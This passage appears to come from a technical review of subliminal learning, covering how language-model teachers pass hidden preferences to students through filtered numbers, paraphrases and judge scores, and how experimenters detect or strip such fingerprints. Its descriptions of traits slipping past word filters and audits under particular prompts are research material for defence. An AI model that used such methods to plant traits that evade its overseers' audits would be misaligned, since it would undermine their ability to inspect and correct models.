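Researchers disagree about which features of the numbers transmit the teacher's preference. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of a particular number also raises the probability of a particular animal. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained students only on tokens without such a link and still found transfer. They traced the signal to a small share of positions, which they called divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would produce different next tokens. After "412, 5", for example, a teacher that prefers cats might continue with 3 and one that prefers owls with 7, while at most other positions both would produce the same token. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappears when training ignores the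 divergence tokens.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data. Blank and colleagues tried to explain how learning those tokens changes answers about animals. They averaged the difference that the cat prompt makes to the model's internal activations $h$ over many requests for numbers:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right]$$

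Adding this vector to the activations has much the same effect as the cat prompt. Researchers call such a vector a steering vector. A second one, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's activations under a neutral prompt. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, and four interventions support the idea that they cause the transfer:

| Intervention | Result |
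|---|---|
| Keep the cat prompt but remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the teacher writes | Training on the numbers transfers almost nothing |
| Drop the cat prompt and add $v_{\text{teacher}}$ instead | Training on the numbers transfers the preference |
| Undo the trained student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to an untrained model | The model names cats much more often |

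On this account, the vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes the numbers it writes, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes visible references to cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. Learning the vector helps the student predict those numbers and also gives it a preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to an untrained model at a single token position, the model's loss on the teacher's numbers fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the full cat prompt.

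This also explains the failures across base models, since another model represents cats with a different vector and learning the teacher's vector would help it little. Students of a teacher steered with a random vector also learned that vector, although it corresponded to no recognisable trait. The explanation is incomplete, because adding or removing a single vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect in Qwen. It also doesn't extend to the digit experiment. When Blank and colleagues trained only that network's constant terms, which can only add a fixed vector, accuracy stayed near 10%.

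### Dependence on low-rank training

Most of these language-model experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by freezing the original weight matrices and training a correction to each. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be.

Nief and colleagues trained students at many ranks, with six generated datasets for each condition. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the teacher's favourite animal:

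| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

For each animal, the effect generally grew with rank and then shrank, but the rank at which it peaked varied widely. Eagles transferred less well than cats at rank 8 but better at rank 128, so testing only one rank can give a misleading comparison. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from prompted teachers when they did this in three open models.

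The title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* is too strong as a general claim. The digit classifier learns subliminally even when all its weights are trainable. When Blank and colleagues steered the teacher's activations directly instead of prompting it, some traits also reached the student under full fine-tuning, though less strongly than with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects in OpenAI models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the method that service uses, so outsiders can't tell whether those results depend on LoRA.

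The two teams disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, plain stochastic gradient descent produced no transfer, even when it reached a similar training loss to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each parameter. They found that a few parameters with very large gradients dominated its updates and masked the weaker signal along $v_{\text{teacher}}$. Nief and colleagues obtained similar transfer with both kinds of optimiser. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the same setting, and the disagreement is unresolved.

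Even the basic rates differ between the teams. For cats, one team reports 67.7% after training and the other 39.0%, although both used the same model, rank and number of examples. The rates before training also differ (2.0% and 9.5%), so the evaluations were not identical. The teams also used different learning rates and numbers of epochs. Any single rate is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a trait transfers in general.

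### Dependence on the prompt

The system prompt during training also matters, even when it contains nothing about animals. Nief and colleagues trained students on the wolf-loving teacher's numbers under one of three prompts and tested each student under all three. One was Qwen's default, which introduces the model as Qwen, another introduced it as ChatGPT, and the third was empty. At rank 32, the percentages of answers containing "wolf" were:

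| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

In each column, the student with matching prompts has the highest score. Under an empty prompt, the Qwen-trained student scored 12.9% and the ChatGPT-trained student scored 13.0%, and both figures hardly changed with rank. Both are above the untrained model's 8.9%, but they probably reflect how often the model says "wolf" under an empty prompt anyway, rather than a small surviving effect. A student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers and tested under each prompt would give a proper baseline.

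Transfer can fail even when the training and testing prompts match. The students of owl-loving and cat-loving teachers showed no effect at rank 32 when both training and testing used the ChatGPT prompt.

To test how the prompt matters, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA corrections on and off at individual tokens. Turning them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, and turning them off only there removed most of it. With an empty system prompt, the same was true of the markers that open and close each turn of the chat. This resembles the conditionalisation that Riché and Warncke found with inoculation prompts. An auditor who tests a student under a new system prompt could easily miss a trait that appears under the original one.

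### Related traits and other tasks

A test for the teacher's own trait can also miss an effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training with each teacher changed the probability of every trait in a set of 30. For teacher trait $z$ and answer $z'$, they computed

$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

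over ten questions $q$, such as a request to name a favourite colour. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The study covered 30 conditions, with various open models, sets of traits and kinds of training data. The data included numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, solutions to GSM8K problems and Python code. In every condition, transfer to related traits was stronger on average than transfer to unrelated ones.

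The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of the 900 cases, and some other trait gained more in the rest. If all 30 traits had been equally likely to gain the most, the teacher's would have come first in 3.3% of cases. The signal is specific to a group of related traits and, to a lesser extent, to the exact trait.

Zhao and Zhong then tested which measurements could predict the whole pattern of gains in Qwen2.5. Steering the untrained model with the teacher's prompt vector predicted it best, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. Two measures based on entangled tokens mostly gave correlations near zero. This favours the steering-vector account, at least for these traits.

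Blank and colleagues also found that some traits transfer much better than others. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were mostly those for which steering the untrained model by adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ changed its answers. Steering could not induce a preference for four of the animals, and those preferences also failed to transfer. For peacocks, however, steering worked well, but the preference appeared in the student only after ten epochs of training instead of two.

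Egan and colleagues used the consistency of the signal to look for an unknown trait. They had one teacher write several datasets for different tasks and fine-tuned the same base model on each, which gave a set of weight updates $\Delta_j$. A useful skill should appear strongly in some updates and weakly in others, whereas the teacher's trait should appear about equally in all of them. Their estimate of the trait's direction is therefore

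$$\hat u \propto \Sigma^{-1} \bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the updates across datasets. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ plays down directions on which the datasets disagree. Amplifying $\hat u$ made the model mention the favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss on the tasks. Egan and colleagues also report subliminal learning on seven new tasks. The method doesn't require anyone to know the trait in advance, but it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also assumes that the trait enters every dataset in a similar way, which the large differences between generated datasets in other studies make doubtful.

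### Transfer through a judge's scores

In the experiments so far, the teacher generated the text that the student trained on. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a student can pick up a trait when it trains only on its own text. They used group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning. The student generates eight outputs for a prompt, a judge model scores them, and the update favours those that score above the group's average.

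The students were two models with between one and two billion parameters, and they wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that preferred a certain animal because of its system prompt or earlier fine-tuning. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, so the student never saw any text from the judge.

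Each run had a partner with the same initial weights, the same prompts and the same training recipe, but with a judge that preferred a different animal. Only the scores differed at first. After the first update, the two students wrote different lists as well, so the text was not fixed throughout training. Let $B$ be the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 questions. The measure of transfer after 80 updates was

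$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{first judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{second judge}}\right)$$

Subtracting the partner run removes changes that have nothing to do with the animal, such as learning the format of the lists. These shared changes varied from run to run by more than the trait's own effect, so comparing with the untrained student could have been badly misleading.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for a total of 48 combinations. They excluded two combinations because the student's lists did not meet their validity requirement. They found transfer in 17 of the rest at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and in one more that narrowly missed that threshold. The effects in those 18 combinations were small, with the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differing by 2% to 18% between the paired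 students. The animals that students named in sampled answers changed in only two of the 12 combinations tested, and the evidence for those two is weak after correction for the number of tests.

Kim and Choi got better evidence that the judge's preference was the cause by intervening on the reward. They scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and half their difference. When they trained on the average alone, transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested, although the students changed as much overall as before.

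In 28 of the 46 valid combinations, they did not establish transfer. That is not evidence that none occurred, since some had only eight pairs of runs. To explain the pattern, they approximated the effect of the first update:

$$\text{change in } S \propto \mathrm{Cov}(d, k)$$

Here $d$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for a list, and $k$ is how much that list's probability rises when the student moves towards the first animal. The judges' scores can differ greatly without any transfer if the differences are unrelated to $k$. If the covariance is negative, the student can move towards the other animal. The covariance can also change during training, so the formula does not predict the outcome of a single run.

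Replacing the judge with a model from another family produced no detectable transfer in any combination. Eight-billion-parameter judges also failed in all 16 tests, even when they came from the student's own family. These judges still scored the lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists than the student's base model did. This is consistent with the number experiments, where transfer also failed between different base models.

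Kim and Choi also identified some of the patterns in the scores. Judges of invented words preferred lists with letters from their animal's name, and judges of numbers preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Changing "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's prompt left the number-size preferences largely intact. Much of the signal therefore comes from the animal's name being in the prompt, whatever the prompt says about the animal.

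They ran the same design with judges prompted to favour rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and the judges again scored only lists of invented words or numbers. After 80 updates, they found transfer in six of 12 combinations, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference, so a developer could not safely assume that the student ends up with the judge's disposition.

### What the number experiments hold fixed

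The number experiments in effect use a coarsening map $c$ that keeps only whether a target is a valid list with no recognisable reference to the trait. A cat-loving teacher and a neutral one can produce label sets that match under $c$. The exact numbers and the distribution they come from still differ, so these experiments don't contradict the identical-data argument.

These experiments do show that an effect can pass through details that readers and filters would miss. In earlier comparisons, the student might merely have copied a visible feature of its targets. That explanation is much less plausible when a student learns from numbers and then prefers cats. If only the data matter, the data must include some regularities that mean nothing to any reader and have no effect on a student from another model family.

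Whether data contain "no recognisable reference" to a trait also depends on how thoroughly someone checks. A program that counted letters would easily find Kim and Choi's letter patterns, but an audit for words about animals would miss them. An experimenter can test part of this by putting the sequences in the prompt of a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on them and asking which animal the writer likes. If the copy answers correctly, a model can detect the trait in the data without being trained on them.

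Number sequences also have no correct continuation, so the experiments can't show what happens when two procedures agree on the right answers. Solutions to mathematics problems would allow a closer test. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and a neutral one solve the same GSM8K problems, and the experimenter keeps only those on which both reach the same answer through the same calculations. The targets would then differ only in wording and layout. If only the student trained on the cat-loving teacher's solutions came to prefer cats, the trait would have passed through mathematically equivalent solutions. Zhao and Zhong's GSM8K condition suggests that this could happen, and a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text can transmit a preference too.

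The failures of subliminal learning across base models suggest a check for experimenters who are comparing two procedures for other reasons. They can train a second student from a different model family on the same two datasets. If the difference between the procedures remains, subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation. If the difference disappears, subliminal learning becomes more plausible, but the check alone isn't conclusive, because one generator's style may also be easier or harder for the second student to learn than it was for the first.

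## Removing the generator's fingerprints before the comparison

Two generators can reach the same answer by the same steps and still differ in layout, variable names or recurring phrases. Regularities like these make up a generator's fingerprint, and the number experiments show that a student can respond to details no reader would notice. To study something else about a procedure, such as its steps, an experimenter can first rewrite both sets of targets into one common form. The method for this canonicalisation depends on the kind of target.

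### A common form for each kind of target

For short answers, a program can do the whole job. It parses each answer and prints it in a normal form, which is one agreed spelling for each value. "6", "6.0", "six cookies" and "12/2" all become "6". Fractions go into lowest terms, units into one system and sets into a fixed order. A good normaliser $N$ satisfies

$$N(y) = N(y') \quad \text{exactly when } y \text{ and } y' \text{ are the same answer}$$

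A program that converts answers to a standard form leaves a trace of the generator if it keeps 1/2 and 0.5 as different strings. But if it rounds 1/3 and 0.33 to the same string, it may turn a wrong answer into a right one. No general method can decide whether two formulas with functions such as sine are equal, so the experimenter should drop the pairs that the program can't settle.

Once both answers in every pair have the same normal form, the two datasets are identical, so any gap between the students must come from random variation or a mistake in the set-up. This makes bare answers a useful control.

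For code, the program parses the source into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure but not its layout. It deletes comments, renames the variables v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance, and prints the tree with a single formatter. It must keep any name that outside code relies on, such as the name of a function that the tests call. Suppose two generators write a function that returns the smallest of three integers. One uses long variable names and many comments, the other uses single letters, and both make the same comparisons in the same order. After this processing, the two functions have identical text. If the second generator calls Python's built-in `min` instead, the texts still differ, as they should, because the functions now work differently.

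Prose is harder, because a model has to do the rewriting. A model that paraphrases a solution directly tends to follow its sentences closely, so it is safer to split the work:

1. An extractor turns each solution into a list of claims, in order, with calculations as equations. Beth's cookie problem gives 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 12 = 96 and 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
2. A third model, unrelated to either generator, receives the question and the list and writes a solution in a fixed format.
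3. The same model, prompt and sampling settings serve both sets, in one shuffled batch without source labels.

The third model is not given the original text, so it can copy a phrase from it only if the extractor kept that phrase. It may still be able to infer the source from the choice and order of claims, but these are part of the content.

### Checking the content and the source

After rewriting, the experimenter has to check that the content is still the same. With code, this means running the old and new versions on the same inputs. With prose, the extractor can list the claims in the rewritten solution, and a program can compare that list with the original one. Comparing only the final answers would miss a mistake that the rewriter corrected in the middle of a solution. The experimenter should also report the error rate for each generator separately, because a rewriter that corrects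 mistakes improves the worse dataset more. When one version of a question fails the check, the experimenter removes the question from both sets.

The second check is a source classifier, a model trained to tell A's rewritten targets from B's. It has to train on rewritten text, since a classifier trained on the originals could fail just because the rewritten text is unfamiliar. Both versions of a question must also go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a question from A's version in training and wrongly attribute B's version to A, which can hide a real fingerprint.

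*Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that a student model's outputs retain sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, that help identify its teacher. Identification was well above the chance rate of 20% but far from reliable. A classifier that only counts words could miss these patterns.

### How much survives a paraphrase

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how strong these fingerprints are. They gave several models the same prompts, trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model, and tested it on 1,000 more from each. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase, translate or summarise the responses, and trained new classifiers on the results. The table gives the percentage of responses that the classifiers attributed to the right model:

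| Text | Five chat models | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Paraphrasing lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about four to six points on the chat and instruction-tuned models. Asking the models for plain text without lists or bold type also had little effect, and accuracy was still 91.4% for the instruction-tuned group. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a quick paraphrase has made two generators' outputs look alike.

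These accuracies probably overstate the problem for matched label sets. The prompts were open-ended, so each model chose its own content, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that content. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning contributes to the fingerprint. Correct solutions to a GSM8K problem can vary much less in content, but nobody has reported the same measurements for solutions with matching steps.

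Students pick up these fingerprints. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on responses from Llama and another on responses from Gemma, a classifier told the two students' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

### A rewriter can add a fingerprint

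In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked whether a teacher can transmit a preference just by paraphrasing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify objects. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times, either with a system prompt stating that it loved a certain animal or with no system prompt.

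A judge model scored every paraphrase from 0 to 1 for fidelity, and the researchers discarded those at or below 0.95. They also deleted paraphrases containing any of a long list of related words, which for dolphins included "sea" and "swim". Fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and then answered 50 questions about their favourite animal, 200 times each. The table gives the percentage of answers naming the teacher's animal:

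| Animal | Untrained | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference between teachers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

Only the preferences for dolphins and eagles transferred strongly. Earlier runs with dog-loving and fly-loving teachers, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no significant transfer. Training on neutral paraphrases also raised the eagle score by 5.3 points, so a comparison with the untrained model would have overstated the teacher's effect by about half.

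In a second experiment, the sentences attacked the animal, for instance by calling a dolphin's appearance bloated. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher, and the gap for eagles was 12.8 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same attacks had no significant effect on either preference, so frequent mentions of the animal do not explain the result.

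The content check was fairly reliable. A second judge rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted. Gisler and colleagues found softened or reversed sentiment in seven of the rejected dolphin sentences. These seven made up 0.3% of the accepted sample. In one, a call to reallocate dolphin budgets had become a call to spend more on dolphins.

The source check was weaker. The researchers compared word counts between the two teachers, without significance tests, and looked for words connected with the animal. Some counts differ a lot. The eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases use "decide" 29 times and "countless" 24 times, while the neutral teacher's use each word once. Each original sentence has about ten paraphrases in the training set, so a few sentences could account for most of these uses. Neither word suggests eagles, but a trained classifier could have shown whether many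 such differences together form a recognisable fingerprint.

Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single model as both teacher and student, tested only animal preferences, and did not investigate the mechanism or have people check the paraphrases. They also note that more varied original sentences might strengthen the effect. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

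The most important detail for canonicalisation is that the model with the preference rewrote sentences from a model without it. The study is a good reason not to let either generator rewrite the targets, but it does not test whether a neutral model can remove a preference from text that a biased model wrote. Testing that would require a dolphin-loving teacher to write the original solutions and a neutral model to rewrite them.

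The nearest evidence on whether rewriting removes a generator's fingerprints comes from watermarks, statistical patterns that developers deliberately add to a model's word choices. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a Qwen model rewrote a teacher's watermarked traces before students from the same family trained on them. With the simplest kind of watermark and mild rewriting, the detector still identified all 15 students at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Developers design watermarks to persist, so an accidental fingerprint may disappear more easily.

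Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also tested paraphrasing in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, rewording only the instructions around each problem and leaving the teacher's solutions unchanged. Students still acquired the teacher's preference in many configurations, but we can infer little from this about rewriting the targets.

Choosing a rewriter from a different model family than the student's seems sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewriter's traits won't transfer. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only between models that started from the same parameters. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, among Pythia and OLMo models, preferences transferred even when teacher and student differed in their initial parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. An experimenter can repeat the comparison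 with a second, unrelated rewriter. If the gap between the students changes a lot, at least one of the rewriters is affecting the result.

### Rewriting changes how well the targets suit the student

A rewriter with no unusual traits can still change the outcome, because its wording may be easier or harder for the student to learn. *Shape of Thought* compares human solutions with solutions from Gemma-2-27B, some with correct final answers and some with wrong ones. In another arm, the same model rewrote the human solutions in its own style. The table gives each student's best test score in percent:

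| Test | Student | Human | Model, wrong answers | Model, correct answers | Human, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 | not tested |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 | not tested |
| Python tasks | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Python tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
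| Python tasks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

In every row, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers improved the student more than training on correct human ones. The paper's explanation is that many of the wrong solutions contain mostly sound steps, and that the model's text is closer to what the student would write itself. At the start of training on MATH, the smaller Gemma student's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong ones. Over five runs, that student averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong model-written ones and 22.3% with correct model-written ones, so the ordering doesn't depend on one lucky run.

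The advantage isn't universal. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the MATH test problems before training, and it reached 56% when trained on human solutions but only 53% when trained on wrong ones. The questions also differ between the MATH training sets, which contain 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 correct ones and 6,076 wrong ones. Each score is the highest a student reached on the test set during training, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

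The last column matters most here. Gemma-2-27B was instructed to keep the logical steps and the final result, yet its rewrites raised scores by 3 to 18 points. The smallest gain is only 15 problems out of 500, but scores improved in all five comparisons.

It is less clear that closeness to the student explains the gains. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average log-probability per token, so $m$ rose by 0.03. The rewritten solution in the paper's example also ends with a "Final Answer" line that the human solution lacks. A student that learns to end this way may score higher partly because the grading program can find its answer.

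Whatever the cause, rewriting only one of two datasets could create or hide a gap of several points. Even if one model rewrites both, the rewriting may help one student more than the other. Reporting $m$ for both datasets before and after rewriting would at least show whether their fit to the student has changed.

### Why a classifier near chance is weak assurance

Suppose a classifier reaches only 51% on the rewritten targets, where guessing gives 50%. The generator's fingerprints may still affect a student, because the student learns from all the targets, while the classifier is given only one at a time.

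Take a single feature, such as beginning with "So", that is present in 51% of A's targets and 49% of B's. (These numbers are invented.) The best rule is to guess A when the feature is present and B when it is absent, which is right for

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.51) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.49) = 0.51$$

of the targets. With 10,000 targets from each generator, the feature appears 5,100 times in one dataset and 4,900 times in the other. The standard error of the difference is

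$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.51 \times 0.49 + 10{,}000 \times 0.49 \times 0.51} \approx 71$$

so the difference of 200 is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than 1% of cases. During training, the feature pushes the student in a consistent direction, while unrelated differences between targets tend to cancel. Whether that push affects anything outside the training distribution is a separate question, but the classifier's score doesn't rule it out.

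The score may also be low because the test was small or the classifier was weak. With 1,000 held-out targets from each generator, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.1 points, so 51% can't be distinguished from chance. Sun and colleagues got accuracies from 66.0% to 87.3% on the same base models' text, depending on which language model they built the classifier from.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that more training data can make a faint signal from the teacher detectable. Each teacher preferred one of 16 animals and wrote only numbers. The researchers compared each student with one trained on a neutral teacher's numbers and checked whether the preferred animal had gained more than every alternative. It had in two of the 16 cases with 1,000 training examples and in 14 with 40,000. With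 fewer examples, the students often favoured a related animal, such as a lion when the teacher preferred tigers.

Another experiment kept the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were distinct. The signal grew with the number of distinct examples, so longer training alone doesn't explain the effect. An audit of a small pilot dataset could therefore miss a trait that the full dataset transmits.

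It is better to check the dataset as a whole. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) studies answers from teacher models with a bias, such as a fondness for the UK, after filters had removed explicit mentions of it. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt. Averaging these differences over the dataset cancels much of the variation between individual answers and leaves what they share.

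They then looked for the topic words closest to this average. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the bias when an unbiased version of the teacher was available and 0.46 when it was not. The teachers expressed the same bias in different words. For the UK, the signature of GPT-4.1's data was close to "telly" and "bloke", while Gemma's was close to "antiques" and "vintage", so a word filter built for one teacher could fail on another. Each dataset had only one bias, present throughout, which probably made the bias easier to find.

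An experimenter who compares two procedures can use a simpler version, because every question has a target from each:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[\phi(y_A(x)) - \phi(y_B(x))\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $\phi$ turns a target into a list of numbers. To see whether $\Delta$ is larger than chance would produce, the experimenter swaps the A and B labels at random within each question, recomputes $\Delta$, and repeats this many times. If the real $\Delta$ is larger than 95% of the random ones, the datasets probably still differ.

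The test can detect only what $\phi$ records, so $\phi$ should include plain token counts as well as meaning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, synthetic sequences that matched the teacher's number frequencies, but ignored the prompt and the preceding numbers, still transmitted much of the preference. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, however, shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, so which features matter seems to depend on the models or the set-up.

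### Rewriting too much

An experimenter could respond to these tests by rewriting the solutions more heavily, but this may remove what is being studied. Suppose A breaks each problem into small parts and B doesn't, and the rewriter turns both solutions into the same three lines. The two students will behave alike, and the experimenter may conclude that breaking problems into parts has no effect on generalisation, even though neither student saw a problem broken into parts.

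The right amount of rewriting depends on the question:

| Question | What to make the same | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Do the steps matter? | Wording, layout and variable names | Every calculation and its order, including mistakes |
| Does the wording matter? | Steps and final answers | Phrasing and tone |
| Does a hidden trait of the generator matter? | Visible content, including any mention of the trait | Exact choice of tokens |

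The last row conflicts with canonicalisation altogether. In the study by Gisler and colleagues, the choice of words carried the preference, so rewriting all the paraphrases into one form might have removed the effect. A null result after such rewriting would apply only to the rewritten data.

Heavy rewriting can also destroy content before it removes the fingerprint. Of the rewriting methods Sun and colleagues tried, summarising was the most drastic and lost the most detail, but their classifier still identified the right chat model 58.1% of the time. When two generators make different claims, a rewriter can't make their texts indistinguishable without changing the claims in at least one of them.

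Rewriting the targets in stages lets the experimenter avoid choosing one level of rewriting in advance. The experimenter trains one pair of students on the raw targets, a second pair after giving both datasets the same layout, a third after also giving them the same wording, and a fourth on the final answers alone. If the gap between the paired students closes when the wording is made the same, wording is the likely cause, provided the rewriting preserved the reasoning steps.

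To check that rewriting preserves the solutions' steps, the experimenter can plant a known difference beforehand, for example by adding a redundant but correct calculation to a tenth of A's solutions. If the extractor no longer finds those calculations in the rewritten text, the rewriter is removing steps, and the experimenter can't conclude that the gap closed because of wording.

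## Targets written by the student compared with targets written by another model

If a student learns more easily from targets in its own style, it should learn most easily from targets it writes itself. Researchers claim that such on-policy training helps the student generalise better to new kinds of problem and forget fewer of its other skills.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on fixed answers. Chu and colleagues (2025) put the first claim in a title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. As *Retaining by Doing* summarises their result, RL can generalise to unseen distributions, while SFT is prone to memorisation. Such a comparison sets one whole pipeline against another. Besides the author of the text, it usually changes several other things:

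- the training signal, which is one reward for a whole output in RL and a target for every token in SFT
- the use of wrong outputs, which RL makes less likely and SFT leaves out
- any penalty for moving away from the initial model
- the learning rate, the limit on gradient size and the number of updates
- the questions that contribute, since RL with a reward for correct answers learns nothing from a question the student never solves

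Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, argue that these accompanying changes could produce the effects that others attribute to on-policy data.

### Narrower tests of forgetting

The four methods in *RL's Razor* cross two of these factors:

| | Correct outputs only | Correct and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The current student writes | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
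| Another model writes | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row kept the student closer to the base model and retained more of its earlier skills. The left column gives the most useful comparison, because 1–0 Reinforce and SFT both only raise the probability of correct outputs. The study also tuned both methods over a range of learning rates and compared the best trade-offs each achieved.

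The two arms in that column differ in more than who wrote the targets. GPT-4o wrote the SFT targets once, whereas the student in the other arm kept writing new ones. GPT-4o also supplied a correct solution to every question, while the student trained with 1–0 Reinforce learned only from questions it could already solve at least occasionally, which may have left it with less to change.

*Retaining by Doing* separates the author from the freshness. One dataset came from the student before training, and another from Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. Both were fixed, both contained only correct responses, and the students trained on them with the same loss. The table shows how many points the students lost on average on tasks outside the trained one:

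| Student | Trained task | Student's own outputs | Llama-3.3-70B's outputs | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | General knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | General knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Arithmetic | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

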